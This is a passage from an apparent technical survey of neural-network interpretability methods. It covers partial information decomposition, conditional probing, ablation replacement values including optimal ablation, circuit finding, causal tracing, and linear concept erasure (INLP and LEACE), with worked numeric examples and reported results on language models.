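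In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) started from decisions instead. A source has unique information if, in some decision problem, a person who sees that source can earn more on average than a person who sees only the other one. This depends on how each source relates to the target, not on how the sources relate to each other. They therefore defined unique information as the smallest value of I(Y;X1|X2) under any joint distribution Q that preserves both source–target relationships, which leaves the rest of the refitted drop as synergy.

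Two independent fair coin flips are enough to compare the definitions. The table gives the results in bits for a target that records both flips and for one that records only the number of heads.

| Target | Alone score of each coin | Refitted drop of each coin | I_min | Bertschinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coins | 1 | 1 | R = 1, U1 = U2 = 0, S = 1 | R = 0, U1 = U2 = 1, S = 0 |
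| Number of heads | 0.5 | 1 | R = 0.5, U1 = U2 = 0, S = 1 | R = 0.5, U1 = U2 = 0, S = 1 |

The definitions disagree completely about the first target. Each coin supplies one bit about every outcome, and I_min compares only the amounts of information, ignoring their content, so it counts one bit as redundant even though the coins have nothing in common. Bertschinger and colleagues wrote that I_min has "serious flaws", and *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a replacement for it. Under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, only the true distribution qualifies as Q, because the target determines both coins. The full refitted drop of 1 bit is then unique, as one would expect.

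One problem with their definition is that redundant information can fall when the target becomes more detailed. This happens with the second target, the number of heads. Both coins relate to it in the same way, so they are equally useful for any decision about it. Neither coin therefore has unique information, and half a bit is redundant. If the target also records which coin landed heads, the redundant information falls to zero. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) identified this problem in *Reconsidering unique information*, and also proved that the definition cannot be extended to Williams and Beer's full scheme for more than two sources without some terms becoming negative.

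Like the number of heads, the target in the four-unit example was the sum of two independent signals. Only unit c carried s2, and its refitted drop was 50%. By the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, c has no unique information, because s1 and s2 predict their sum equally well. Most researchers would still call c's contribution unique, meaning that no other unit can replace it. The refitted drop is enough to support that claim, but anyone claiming unique information in the PID sense must also say which definition they are using.

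Many studies use a simpler rule and take the smaller of the two alone scores as the redundant information. For the two-coin target, this rule gives the same answer as I_min. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call it canonical for normally distributed variables but say that in general it gives only an upper bound on redundancy. They note that many definitions of redundancy agree in practical cases, but that no single one is best everywhere because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible.

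### Information that a restricted readout can use

So far the readout has been ideal, but most researchers use a linear one. The best linear prediction of XOR is the constant ½, even with both inputs available, so the refitted drop from removing either input is zero. With a small nonlinear network as the readout, the drop is 1 bit. A refitted drop of zero therefore means that the group has no unique or synergistic information that this kind of readout can extract.

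Using the most powerful possible readout would make many comparisons pointless. Each layer in a simple network is computed from the layer before it, so the later layer can't add any mutual information with a property beyond what the earlier layer already has. With an ideal readout, its refitted drop would always be zero, even if it had made a hard-to-read property easy to read. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, similarly point out that replacing every sentence with a unique integer preserves all the mutual information, though a language model's activations are more useful.

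They build on *usable information*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020 under the name V-information. The researcher chooses a family of readouts, V, such as all linear ones. Entropy is then the lowest loss any readout in V can reach, and the alone score and refitted drop follow from it as before. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. For example, a layer that computes the XOR of two inputs gives a linear readout a bit it couldn't get from the inputs.

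Conditional probing measures a refitted drop in usable information. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline together with the layer of interest, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the layer. Subtracting the second probe's performance from the first's gives what the layer adds to the baseline. The more common comparison trains separate probes on the layer and the baseline, then subtracts the baseline's score from the layer's. In PID terms, that gives U1 − U2, the layer's unique information minus the baseline's, so the result is lower when the baseline has information that the layer lacks.

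Hewitt and colleagues tested both comparisons on ELMo, a language model with a word-embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, and two layers that add context. They used the embedding layer as the baseline. For coarse parts of speech, the first contextual layer alone scored 0.20 bits higher than the baseline alone, and the second scored 0.16 bits higher. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline from the first contextual layer to the second came from the second layer losing information that the embeddings already contained.

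The results were similar for RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve contextual layers. Subtracting the score of the embeddings alone from the score of each layer alone suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information not available from the embeddings persists into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same trends.

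Conditional probing doesn't separate unique from synergistic information. For example, a layer might record only whether a word is being used as a part of speech that is unusual for that word. This flag alone would be little help in predicting the part of speech. Combined with the word's identity, it could be enough to determine the part of speech, and conditional probing would attribute the entire gain over the word's identity alone to the layer.

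### Splitting the refitted drop

Two methods from 2024 are meant to divide the refitted drop, also called LOCO, into parts. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) introduces one of them, DIP, for squared error and two groups of inputs. DIP writes the joint score as the sum of each group's score alone, a contribution from interactions and a contribution from dependencies. Interactions are effects that no sum of separate functions of the two groups can reproduce, and dependencies are statistical relationships between the groups.

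This split separates XOR from suppression. In XOR the inputs are independent, so the entire gain from combining them is an interaction. In the correlated pair the target is a plain sum, so there is no interaction. At r = −0.9, the dependency term adds 90% to the alone score of 5%, giving a refitted drop of 95%. At r = 0.9, it subtracts 90% from the alone score of 95%, giving a refitted drop of 5%. But the dependency term is also a net value, so overlap and suppression can cancel within it.

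*Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) describes the other method, Hi-Fi, which computes how much a component adds to many sets of other components, refitting each time. The unique part is the smallest gain, the redundant part is the component's score on its own minus the smallest gain, and the synergistic part is the largest gain minus the component's score on its own. Hi-Fi also identifies which other variables produce the redundancy and the synergy. Suppression and interaction both count as synergy.

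With only two groups, Hi-Fi compares two gains, the alone score and the refitted drop, and takes the smaller as the unique part. This is the highest value that the three PID equations allow, and it always makes either the redundant or the synergistic part zero. For the correlated pair, Hi-Fi gives 5% unique and 90% redundant at r = 0.9, and 5% unique and 90% synergistic at r = −0.9. These results are reasonable, but for the source that Halder and colleagues made from three bits, the alone score and the refitted drop are both 2 bits. Hi-Fi would count both bits as unique, although only one is.

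The results also depend on the kind of model refitted, so the Hi-Fi paper recommends repeating the analysis with several kinds. A follow-up, *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025), computes the contributions separately for each example in the dataset, and averaging these values gives the ordinary refitted drop.

### Decompositions of language models

Neural network researchers first applied information measures to single units. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, computed the mutual information between each unit and the correct class in small image classifiers, which amounts to an alone score in bits. Across a whole network trained on handwritten digits, ablating the lowest-scoring units first did more damage than ablating units at random. The scores predicted damage better within a single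 layer, at least with the common ReLU activation function. Amjad and colleagues suggested using PID to account for the redundancy and synergy that single-unit scores miss.

The largest application to attention heads so far is by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They had models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families generate 100-token answers to prompts on six kinds of task, and recorded the size of each head's output at every token. For DeepSeek V2 Lite they used experts instead of heads. Experts are alternative blocks that each process only some tokens. They computed synergy and redundancy for every pair of components, and ranked each component by how far its interactions leaned towards synergy rather than redundancy. Middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and early and late layers as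 the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, which has public training checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

The target in these calculations is the pair's own activity at the next token. High synergy therefore means that two heads together predict their own future activity better than either does alone, not that they jointly carry information about the correct answer. The size of a head's output also leaves out the vector's direction, a simplification that the paper acknowledges. The paper's stated definition of redundancy is I_min, which can label two unrelated sources redundant because they supply equal amounts of information.

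Ablation partly supported the ranking. In all four models, ablating components from most to least synergistic changed the next-token predictions more than ablating them in random order did, on average over five random orders. In a second test, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter and least when they added it to the most redundant quarter.

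They also fine-tuned a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, updating only half of its heads, with five runs for each choice of heads. Under reinforcement learning, updating the most synergistic half worked better than updating a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations, and better than updating the most redundant half by about 5. Under supervised fine-tuning, the choice made no significant difference.

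These experiments show that the highly ranked heads matter, but not that synergy is the reason. Those heads cluster in the middle layers, while the random ones come from the whole model, so any other property that makes middle layers important would give the same result. Ablating random heads from the same layers would be a fairer control. A more direct test would remove heads in pairs and refit. Removing both hurts performance no more than removing one if they are XOR inputs, but far more than the two separate removals combined if they are copies.

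In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) did use task performance as the target. They studied ten attention heads in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model must finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured performance as the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. They tested all 1,024 combinations of intact and ablated heads, using mean ablation and five sets of prompts, and applied the Hi-Fi formulas without refitting.

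Some heads looked unimportant alone but useful in combination. Restoring head 10.0 (layer 10, head 0) while the other nine stayed ablated lowered performance by 0.24, but restoring it in its most favourable combination raised performance by 0.78. The strongest synergy was between heads that detect repeated patterns and heads that suppress the repeated name. One pair of heads that both help detect the repetition was purely redundant. According to the summary table's caption, pairs of heads with the same role are mostly redundant, but the table's numbers show more synergy than redundancy for both roles listed.

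Aghilar and colleagues built the decomposition out of ablations, so ablation can't confirm it independently. They report a perfect correlation with a standard one-head patching score, but explain that the two are equal by definition. Their results also describe what the trained network relies on, not what information the heads carry. The smallest gain from head 9.6 was −1.21, so in one combination restoring the head made performance much worse. An ideal refitted readout could ignore the head, so the gain would never be negative.

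Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied PID to whole inputs for 26 models on four multiple-choice datasets. The two sources were the image and the text, and the target was the model's own answer. To estimate what the model would answer from one source alone, they replaced the other with noise, again without refitting. Redundant information and information unique to the image were consistently small. On two datasets, one for general visual reasoning and one for detecting objects that aren't there, most of the variation came from synergy. On the other two, which included medical questions, synergy was lower and the text contributed more unique information. Decoding an answer from each intermediate layer showed three phases of processing.

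As a behavioural check, Xiu and colleagues removed the image and measured the loss of accuracy. That loss can show how much a model depends on the image, but it reflects both the image's unique information and the synergy between image and text, so it can't confirm how much each contributes.

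## How much of a frozen drop comes from the value put in place of the activation?

Ablating a component removes the information in its activation, but it also inserts a replacement value that later layers process like any other activation. A misleading replacement can reduce performance more than the missing information does. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, misleading replacement values accounted for at least two-thirds of the drop from mean ablation and at least 89% of the drop from zero ablation for the median component of GPT-2 small.

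### Replacement values in a linear readout

The formula for the frozen drop assumes that ablation sets each unit to its mean. Other values give different drops, even when they remove the same information.

Let g be the group's contribution to the prediction and g_new the contribution of the replacement values. The errors of a least-squares readout are uncorrelated with its inputs, so the squared error rises by the average of (g − g_new)². This formula applies to all the usual choices of replacement values.

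If every unit in the group is set to zero, g_new is zero and the drop is the variance of g plus the square of its mean. Zeroing a unit whose activation hardly varies can therefore cause a large drop just because its mean is far from zero. If each unit is set to its mean instead, the drop is only the variance of g.

*Resampling* takes the group's activations from another input chosen at random, and permutation does the same for a whole dataset at once. In both cases g and g_new are independent and have the same variance, so their difference has twice that variance. Hooker and Mentch proved this doubling for shuffling. Half of the drop is the lost contribution, and half is noise from the replacement.

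In *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, Merrick formally defines the resampling measure as the expected increase in loss when a random value from an input's own distribution replaces the actual value. He averages over several draws per example and adds a confidence interval. More draws make the estimate more precise but don't remove the doubling, because he computes the loss for each draw and then averages the losses.

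A researcher can also use *conditional resampling*, which draws the group's values from their distribution given the remaining units. The new values are then consistent with the rest of the layer, and g and g_new differ only in the part that cannot be predicted from the remaining units. For normally distributed units, the variance of that part equals the refitted drop. Because the part varies independently in g and g_new, the drop under conditional resampling is twice the refitted drop.

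Replacing the group with its best linear prediction from the remaining units avoids this noise. The drop then exactly equals the refitted drop, because the readout receives the same signal that refitting would have given it.

The table applies these rules to x1 in the earlier two-unit example, where y = x1 + x2 and the correlation is 0.9. Both units now have a mean of 2.

| Replacement for x1 | Increase in squared error | Share of target variance |
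|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 132% |
| Value from another input | 2 | 53% |
| Mean | 1 | 26% |
| Random draw given x2 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Best linear prediction from x2 | 0.19 | 5% |

The first three replacements all remove all the information x1 carries about the input, yet the largest drop they produce is five times the smallest. At a correlation of −0.9, replacing x1 with a random draw given x2 produces a drop of 190% of the target's variance, although a refitted drop can never exceed 100%.

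Resampling a group must take all its values from the same other input. Shuffling each unit separately removes the correlations inside the group as well, and the drop becomes the variance of g plus the sum of the single-unit frozen drops. For a group made up of x1 and x2 with a correlation of 0.9, shuffling them together raises the squared error by 7.6, and shuffling them separately raises it by 5.8. At −0.9, the increases are 0.4 and 2.2, because separate shuffling stops the two units from cancelling.

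### Combinations that the network never saw

Changing one unit's activation has the same effect on a linear readout regardless of the other units' activations. Most of a neural network is nonlinear, so the damage from a replacement value can depend on whether it fits with the remaining activations. Zeros, means and resampled values are chosen without regard to those activations, so they can produce combinations that never occurred in training (the *off-distribution problem*).

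For example, suppose units a and b always equal a signal s, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is also the target. The network outputs b + 3·|a − b|. Since a = b on every input, the second term is always zero and the prediction is perfect. Removing that term would not reduce the training error.

If we set a to its mean of 0, the output becomes b + 3·|b|, and the squared error averages nine times the variance of the target. Taking a from another input doubles the error to 18 times the variance. Yet neither replacement removes any necessary information, since b alone gives the right answer. If we instead draw a from its distribution conditional on b, we get the original value back, so the drop is zero.

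Simulations by Hooker and Mentch show how trained models behave when shuffling produces inputs unlike their training data. They fitted linear models, random forests and neural networks to ten datasets of 200 examples, with ten inputs per example. Two of the inputs, x1 and x2, had equal effects on the target. When these two were strongly correlated (a parameter of 0.9), shuffling without refitting made them look more important in the random forests and neural networks, but not in the linear models.

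They traced the problem to extrapolation, using a simpler target equal to x1 plus noise. The second input, x2, was correlated with x1 but had no effect of its own. Shuffling either input produced combinations, such as a high x1 with a low x2, for which there was little or no training data. In that region, a decision tree averages training examples that match the query on only one of the two inputs. Some trees match on x2, so x2 influences the forest's predictions and is wrongly scored as important.

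The neural networks failed differently, because their predictions varied much more from network to network away from the training data. Hooker and Mentch found this by training 100 networks, each with 20 hidden units. Part of an input's apparent importance therefore came from arbitrary fluctuations that would have been different in another network.

They compared shuffling with four measures that avoid this region or retrain the model:

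- drawing the input conditionally on the others, without refitting
- dropping the input and refitting
- shuffling the input and refitting
- drawing the input conditionally and refitting

All four measures ranked the inputs in the same order for all three kinds of model, apart from random variation. They also gave x1 and x2 less importance when the two were correlated, whereas shuffling without refitting gave them more. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch proved that the four measures have approximately the same expected value up to a constant factor. So conditional resampling should be grouped with the refitted drop, even though it changes no weights.

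The choice also affected results on a real dataset. In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when the researchers shuffled it and refitted the forest. They warned that someone who selected inputs by permutation might keep temperature and discard the year, which could harm later analysis.

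Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also blame extrapolation errors for the flaws in unrestricted permutation. Their alternatives include a conditional measure and one based on *knockoffs*, which are synthetic inputs that imitate the correlations among the real ones. Both require a model of how the inputs depend on each other. The conditional distribution can rarely be calculated exactly for real inputs, but Hooker and Mentch could do so because they had generated their data.

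Conditional resampling is even less useful for units inside a network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* points out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely. Almost any change to one neuron therefore takes the layer off distribution. A value sampled conditionally on the other neurons would avoid this, but it would be nearly the same as the original activation, so the drop would be close to zero for almost every neuron, including those the network relies on.

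### The constant that does the least damage

*Optimal ablation* replaces a component with the constant that minimizes the ablated network's expected loss, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the ablated and intact networks, so the drop measures how much the predictions change. It can be large even if removing the component would make the answers more accurate.

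Optimal ablation gives the smallest drop of any *total ablation*, meaning any replacement that is independent of the current input. To see why, let L(c) be the expected loss when the component always has the value c. If a total ablation draws the replacement at random, its expected loss is the average of L(c) over the values it might draw. That average cannot be lower than the minimum of L, which is the loss under optimal ablation. The argument covers zeros, means and resampled activations, but not conditional draws, which depend on the input through the remaining units.

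Choosing the best constant is meant to separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information that later layers used. *Spoofing* occurs when the replacement value gives later layers wrong information, either by making one input look like another or by being inconsistent with the other activations. Every total ablation deletes all the component's information about the input, so any drop beyond the one measured with the best constant must come from spoofing.

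A classifier with two equally likely inputs illustrates the difference. It assigns probability 1 to the correct class for each input, and depends entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If that component's information were missing, a sensible prediction would be 50% for each class, for a loss of 1 bit. If the component instead has the value it takes for the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong class and its loss is infinite. This replacement value can be on distribution, so keeping activations realistic doesn't prevent spoofing.

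The best constant has no general formula, so the paper finds it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. It uses a separate constant for each token position and applies the method to all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time. The task is again indirect object identification, where the answer is a name.

The comparison also includes *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces the activation with its value on the same prompt with different names. The replacement still depends on the input because most of the sentence stays the same, so this isn't a total ablation. The method also needs a suitable counterfactual for every prompt, which may be difficult or impossible to construct outside simple tasks.

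| Replacement | Average drop (KL divergence) | Optimal drop as a share of this one, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% | 0.59 |
| Another input | 0.0559 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |

With a linear readout and squared error, the optimal drop would be 100% of the mean-ablation drop and 50% of the resampling drop. The measured shares are 33% and 18%, so the mean is a poor choice of constant for a typical component of this network. Averaged over components, the mean-ablation drop is almost 12 times the optimal drop. This gap is larger than the typical one, so a minority of components with large drops must account for much of it.

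The replacement value also changes how components rank by importance. The ranking from zero ablation matches the one from counterfactual ablation only moderately well, and the ranking from optimal ablation matches it best. This is encouraging, but the counterfactual ranking isn't known to be correct. The paper argues that counterfactual ablation was the best earlier measure of deletion because the replacement shares so much with the original prompt.

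### Circuits and factual recall

The replacement value matters more when a researcher ablates many components at once. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that can perform a task while the rest is ablated. Here, a circuit consists of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. The paper reports a separate search for circuits under each kind of ablation, so each search could select the edges that worked best with that ablation.

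For indirect object identification, circuits with 1,000 edges matched the full model's predictions more closely under optimal ablation, with a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest loss on a task where the model has to complete a later year, with prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18".

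Researchers had found circuits for both tasks by hand. Under the other replacement values, these circuits looked poor because the search found smaller ones with 84–85% lower loss on the first task and 70–84% lower loss on the second. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had only 29% and 42% lower loss than the manual ones. Much of the manual circuits' apparent failure could therefore have come from misleading values in the ablated edges.

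The paper acknowledges a weakness in this interpretation. Optimising the constants can activate mechanisms that the intact model wasn't using, especially if several paths lead to the same answer. The paper considers this unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. But the risk grows with the number of ablated components, since each adds constants that training can adjust to improve the circuit's performance. A low loss shows that the circuit can do the task with suitable constants, but it is weaker evidence about what the intact model does.

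Replacement values can also change where a model seems to store facts. *Causal tracing* corrupts the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores the original activations of a few layers to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. The corruption is usually random noise. In GPT-2 XL, noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while using optimal constants instead reduced it to 8.7%.

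Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability with noise and 42.6% with constants, the latter for layers 30–34. In the middle of the network, windows centred on layers 15–23 recovered less with constants than with noise, averaging 1.7% and 7.0% respectively. The higher peak with constants is partly expected, since they were trained to favour recovery, although they were tested on different prompts. The lower values in the middle layers are better evidence that noise had spread small effects across layers that contribute little.

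### Why the best constant doesn't remove the effect of correlation

In a linear readout, replacing the group with a constant c adds the same number, w_G′c, to every prediction. Choosing the best constant is therefore the same as refitting the intercept with every other weight fixed. For squared error, the best intercept makes the average error zero, and so does setting the group to its mean.

Optimal ablation therefore gives the same drop as mean ablation in this case. It removes the effects of an unsuitable average and the extra noise from resampling, but it cannot move weight onto a correlated unit. In the four-unit example, the best constant for a, the copy in use, is its mean, zero, so the drop from ablating a is still 50%, even though refitting would recover all of it using b.

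Spoofing can remain in a nonlinear network for the same reason. When the output is b + 3·|a − b|, the best constant for a is again zero, and the drop is nine times the target's variance because no constant can agree with b on every input. The paper similarly warns that a component that normally carries strong and exact information may have no neutral value.

One solution is to train the network with *dropout*, which sets random units to zero at each training step, so later layers learn to treat zero as a missing signal. Zero ablation then measures the effect of deletion more accurately. But dropout also leads the network to spread the same computation over many units, which changes the redundancy the researcher wanted to measure.

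*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that replacing a unit's activation with a constant shifts intercepts inside a network as well. Suppose a unit feeds a linear map and is fixed at the value c. Then we can delete the unit and add c times its outgoing weights to the next layer's intercepts, or biases. The smaller network gives exactly the same outputs as the ablated one.

He also derives an approximate formula for the best constant. For each example i, let a_i be the unit's activation, g_i the slope of the loss with respect to that activation, and h_i its curvature. Moving the activation to c changes the loss by approximately g_i(c − a_i) + ½h_i(c − a_i)². Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

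c* = (Σ h_i a_i − Σ g_i) / Σ h_i

as long as the total curvature is positive. If the slopes are zero, c* is an average of the activations that gives more weight to examples on which the loss is more sensitive to the unit. If the curvature is also the same on every example, c* is the ordinary mean.

Suppose a unit has activation 0 on three examples and 4 on a fourth, the slopes are zero, and the curvature is 1 on the first three and 9 on the fourth. The mean activation is 1, but the best constant replacement is 3. The mean would raise the average loss by 10.5, and the best constant would raise it by 4.5. The formula is only a local approximation, so it may fail when the replacement is far from the original activations.

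When the unit affects the final scores linearly and the loss is the squared change in those scores, the best constant to put in place of the unit's activation is its mean. The drop is then the unit's variance times the sum of its squared outgoing weights, which is the linear frozen drop summed over the outputs. Some pruning methods use the variance alone. Asiaee tested this on networks with ReLU units, where multiplying a unit's activation by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

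After such rescalings, the sets of units that the variance method kept overlapped by 0.35, where 1 means identical sets and random choice gives about 0.33. The score that includes the outgoing weights kept the same units every time. The rescaled networks compute the same function, so a measure of what the network relies on must select the same units in all of them.

Asiaee's method also allows an affine replacement, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the retained units. It fits this replacement by least squares, again giving more weight to examples with higher curvature, and then moves the deleted unit's outgoing weights onto the retained units and the intercept. For a linear readout with squared error, this is the same as refitting after removal, so the resulting drop is the refitted drop. It differs from the frozen drop under the best constant only because the replacement may depend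 on the retained units.

These differences can disappear if the whole network is trained further. Asiaee pruned the final block of DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier, and fine-tuned every version by the same amount. All the methods, including choosing units at random, finished within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy.

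## Is a property gone from a layer once the direction a probe found is removed?

A property usually remains in a layer after a researcher removes the direction a probe found. A linear probe finds one weighted combination of activations that predicts the property, but other combinations in the same layer often predict it too. A new probe trained on the layer after the removal can therefore be as accurate as the first.

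This is a problem for a common way of testing whether a network uses a property. Researchers train a linear probe on a layer's activations h, scale its weights to length 1, and call the result the direction ŵ. They then run the network while subtracting the part of the activations that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The frozen drop of a direction is the task accuracy lost when that direction is removed. Researchers usually take a large drop as evidence that the network depends on the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) points out that both conclusions assume the property is no longer in the layer.

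### A second copy

Jiang's counterexample is a layer in which two units carry the same binary property, so h = (y, y), like the copies a and b in the four-unit example. If the probe uses only the first unit, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a refitted probe can use the second unit and be as accurate as before. Task accuracy falls sharply if the rest of the network uses the first unit and stays the same if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the network could do the task without the property, because the property is still in the layer in both cases.

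If the two units are exact copies, a probe trained with weight decay would weight them equally, and removing the direction (1, 1) would erase both. But if the units differ in noise, the property can remain after the probe's direction is removed. For example, let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Unit 1 carries y plus normal noise with variance 0.01, and unit 2 carries y plus independent normal noise with variance 0.04.

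The best linear probe gives x1, the less noisy unit, four times as much weight as x2, so its direction is (4, 1). Removing that direction leaves only the perpendicular combination, x1 − 4·x2, which equals −3y plus noise with variance 0.01 + 16 × 0.04 = 0.65. A probe refitted to this combination still classifies 99.99% of examples correctly.

### Refitted probes in trained networks

Jiang trained small networks on three tasks that require keeping track of a changing state:

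- Parity: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even
- S3: the result of a series of rearrangements of three items, with six possible answers
- Dyck-2: the number of brackets currently open, up to ten

The probes had to decode the correct answer at each position. The 60 networks covered five architectures, each with four layers and four random seeds. The architectures were a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which, like recurrent networks, carry a running state along the sequence.

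After Jiang removed one direction, the refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 networks. The two exceptions were both Mamba networks on Parity, and only one of them changed substantially. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer's first layer on Dyck-2 and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba's last layer on Parity. A probe for more than two classes has several directions, and refitted probes also recovered after all of them were removed. Yet on Dyck-2, removing a single direction reduced the networks' task accuracy by close to a third.

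Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same thing in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They studied an intervention meant to improve mathematical reasoning by suppressing the directions that distinguish languages. To find these directions, they averaged a layer's activations over 7,500 mathematics problems in each of eleven languages and took the ten directions that separate the averages. They then removed these directions from activations on a second set of problems and tried to decode the language.

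The table compares a frozen probe trained on the original activations with a refitted probe trained on the edited ones. Before the edit, accuracy was 100% in every model, and guessing would give about 9%.

| Model | Frozen probe, language directions removed | Frozen probe, high-variance directions removed | Refitted probe, either removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
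| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

As a control, Punglia and colleagues removed the high-variance directions, which they had found without using any language labels. In three of the four models, this lowered the frozen probe's accuracy about as much as removing the language directions did. Removing ten random directions had no effect. So a frozen probe's failure doesn't show that the removed directions were specific to language. The refitted probe's accuracy stayed above 99.7% in every setting they tested, including the removal of 100 directions.

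### Three claims and the evidence for each

These experiments involve three claims that are easy to confuse, and each needs a different measurement.

| Claim | Measurement that supports it |
|---|---|
| The removal disturbs this particular probe | Accuracy of the original probe on the edited activations |
| Probes of this kind can no longer decode the property | Accuracy of a refitted probe on held-out edited activations, compared with chance |
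| The trained network needed the property | Task performance once refitted probes are at chance, compared with equally large removals that spare the property |

The second measurement requires training only one more probe, and conditional probing refits its probes for the same reason. If the refitted probe still succeeds, the drop in task performance can only show whether the network relies on the removed directions. The third claim is about the network with its trained weights, and later layers may compensate for the loss even if the refitted probe fails.

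A change in behavior can also have an unintended cause. On Qwen2.5-7B, one version of the language intervention raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of answers in the language of the problem fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, so fewer answers were both correct and in the right language. In most of the models, Punglia and colleagues got similar accuracy gains without editing activations, by giving the worked examples in English or Chinese.

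### Removing one direction after another

If one removal isn't enough, the obvious remedy is to repeat it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this method as *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses, by projecting the activations onto its null space (the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero).
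3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on vectors for words with a strong male or female association. At first, a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. The researchers expected this, since INLP is designed only to defeat linear classifiers.

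Each round also removes one dimension of the space for a binary property, and can remove many more for a property with many classes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that the activations shrink with every projection and eventually reach zero, and proposes using the gradients of a nonlinear probe instead.

### When one direction is enough

Removing a single direction can prevent every linear probe from detecting a binary property, provided it is the right direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant prediction if and only if all classes have the same mean activation, or equivalently, every activation has zero covariance with every class label. The result holds for any convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

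One half of the proof shows that if all classes have the same mean activation, no linear probe can beat a constant prediction under a convex loss. Because the loss is convex, a probe's average loss within a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. For a linear probe, that average prediction is the prediction at the class's mean activation. If the means are equal, this prediction is the same for every class, so always predicting it does at least as well as the probe.

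For a binary property, let σ be the vector of covariances between the activations and the property, which points along the line between the two class means. The least-squares probe has weights w = S⁻¹σ, where S is the covariance matrix of the activations. These weights account for noise and correlations, so they usually point in a different direction from σ. In the noisy example, σ is (1, 1) but the probe's direction is (4, 1). Removing the probe's direction therefore leaves a gap between the class means that a refitted probe can use.

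The method that gives *LEACE* its name, least-squares concept erasure, closes the gap in three steps. It first whitens the activations, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then projects out the directions that covary with the property, and finally reverses the whitening. For a binary property, this reduces to

r(h) = h − σ · w′(h − μ) / (w′σ)

where μ is the mean activation. LEACE thus uses the probe's weights to decide how much to subtract, but subtracts it along the line between the class means. Among all linear edits that equalise the means, with or without an added constant, it changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

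*Mean projection* is a simpler alternative that uses σ for both purposes. The table compares three ways of editing the two noisy units.

| Edit | Amount subtracted | Mean squared change | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's direction | (4, 1) × (4·x1 + x2)/17 | 1.48 | 99.99% |
| Mean projection | (1, 1) × (x1 + x2)/2 | 2.03 | 50% |
| LEACE | (1, 1) × (4·x1 + x2)/5 | 2.02 | 50% |

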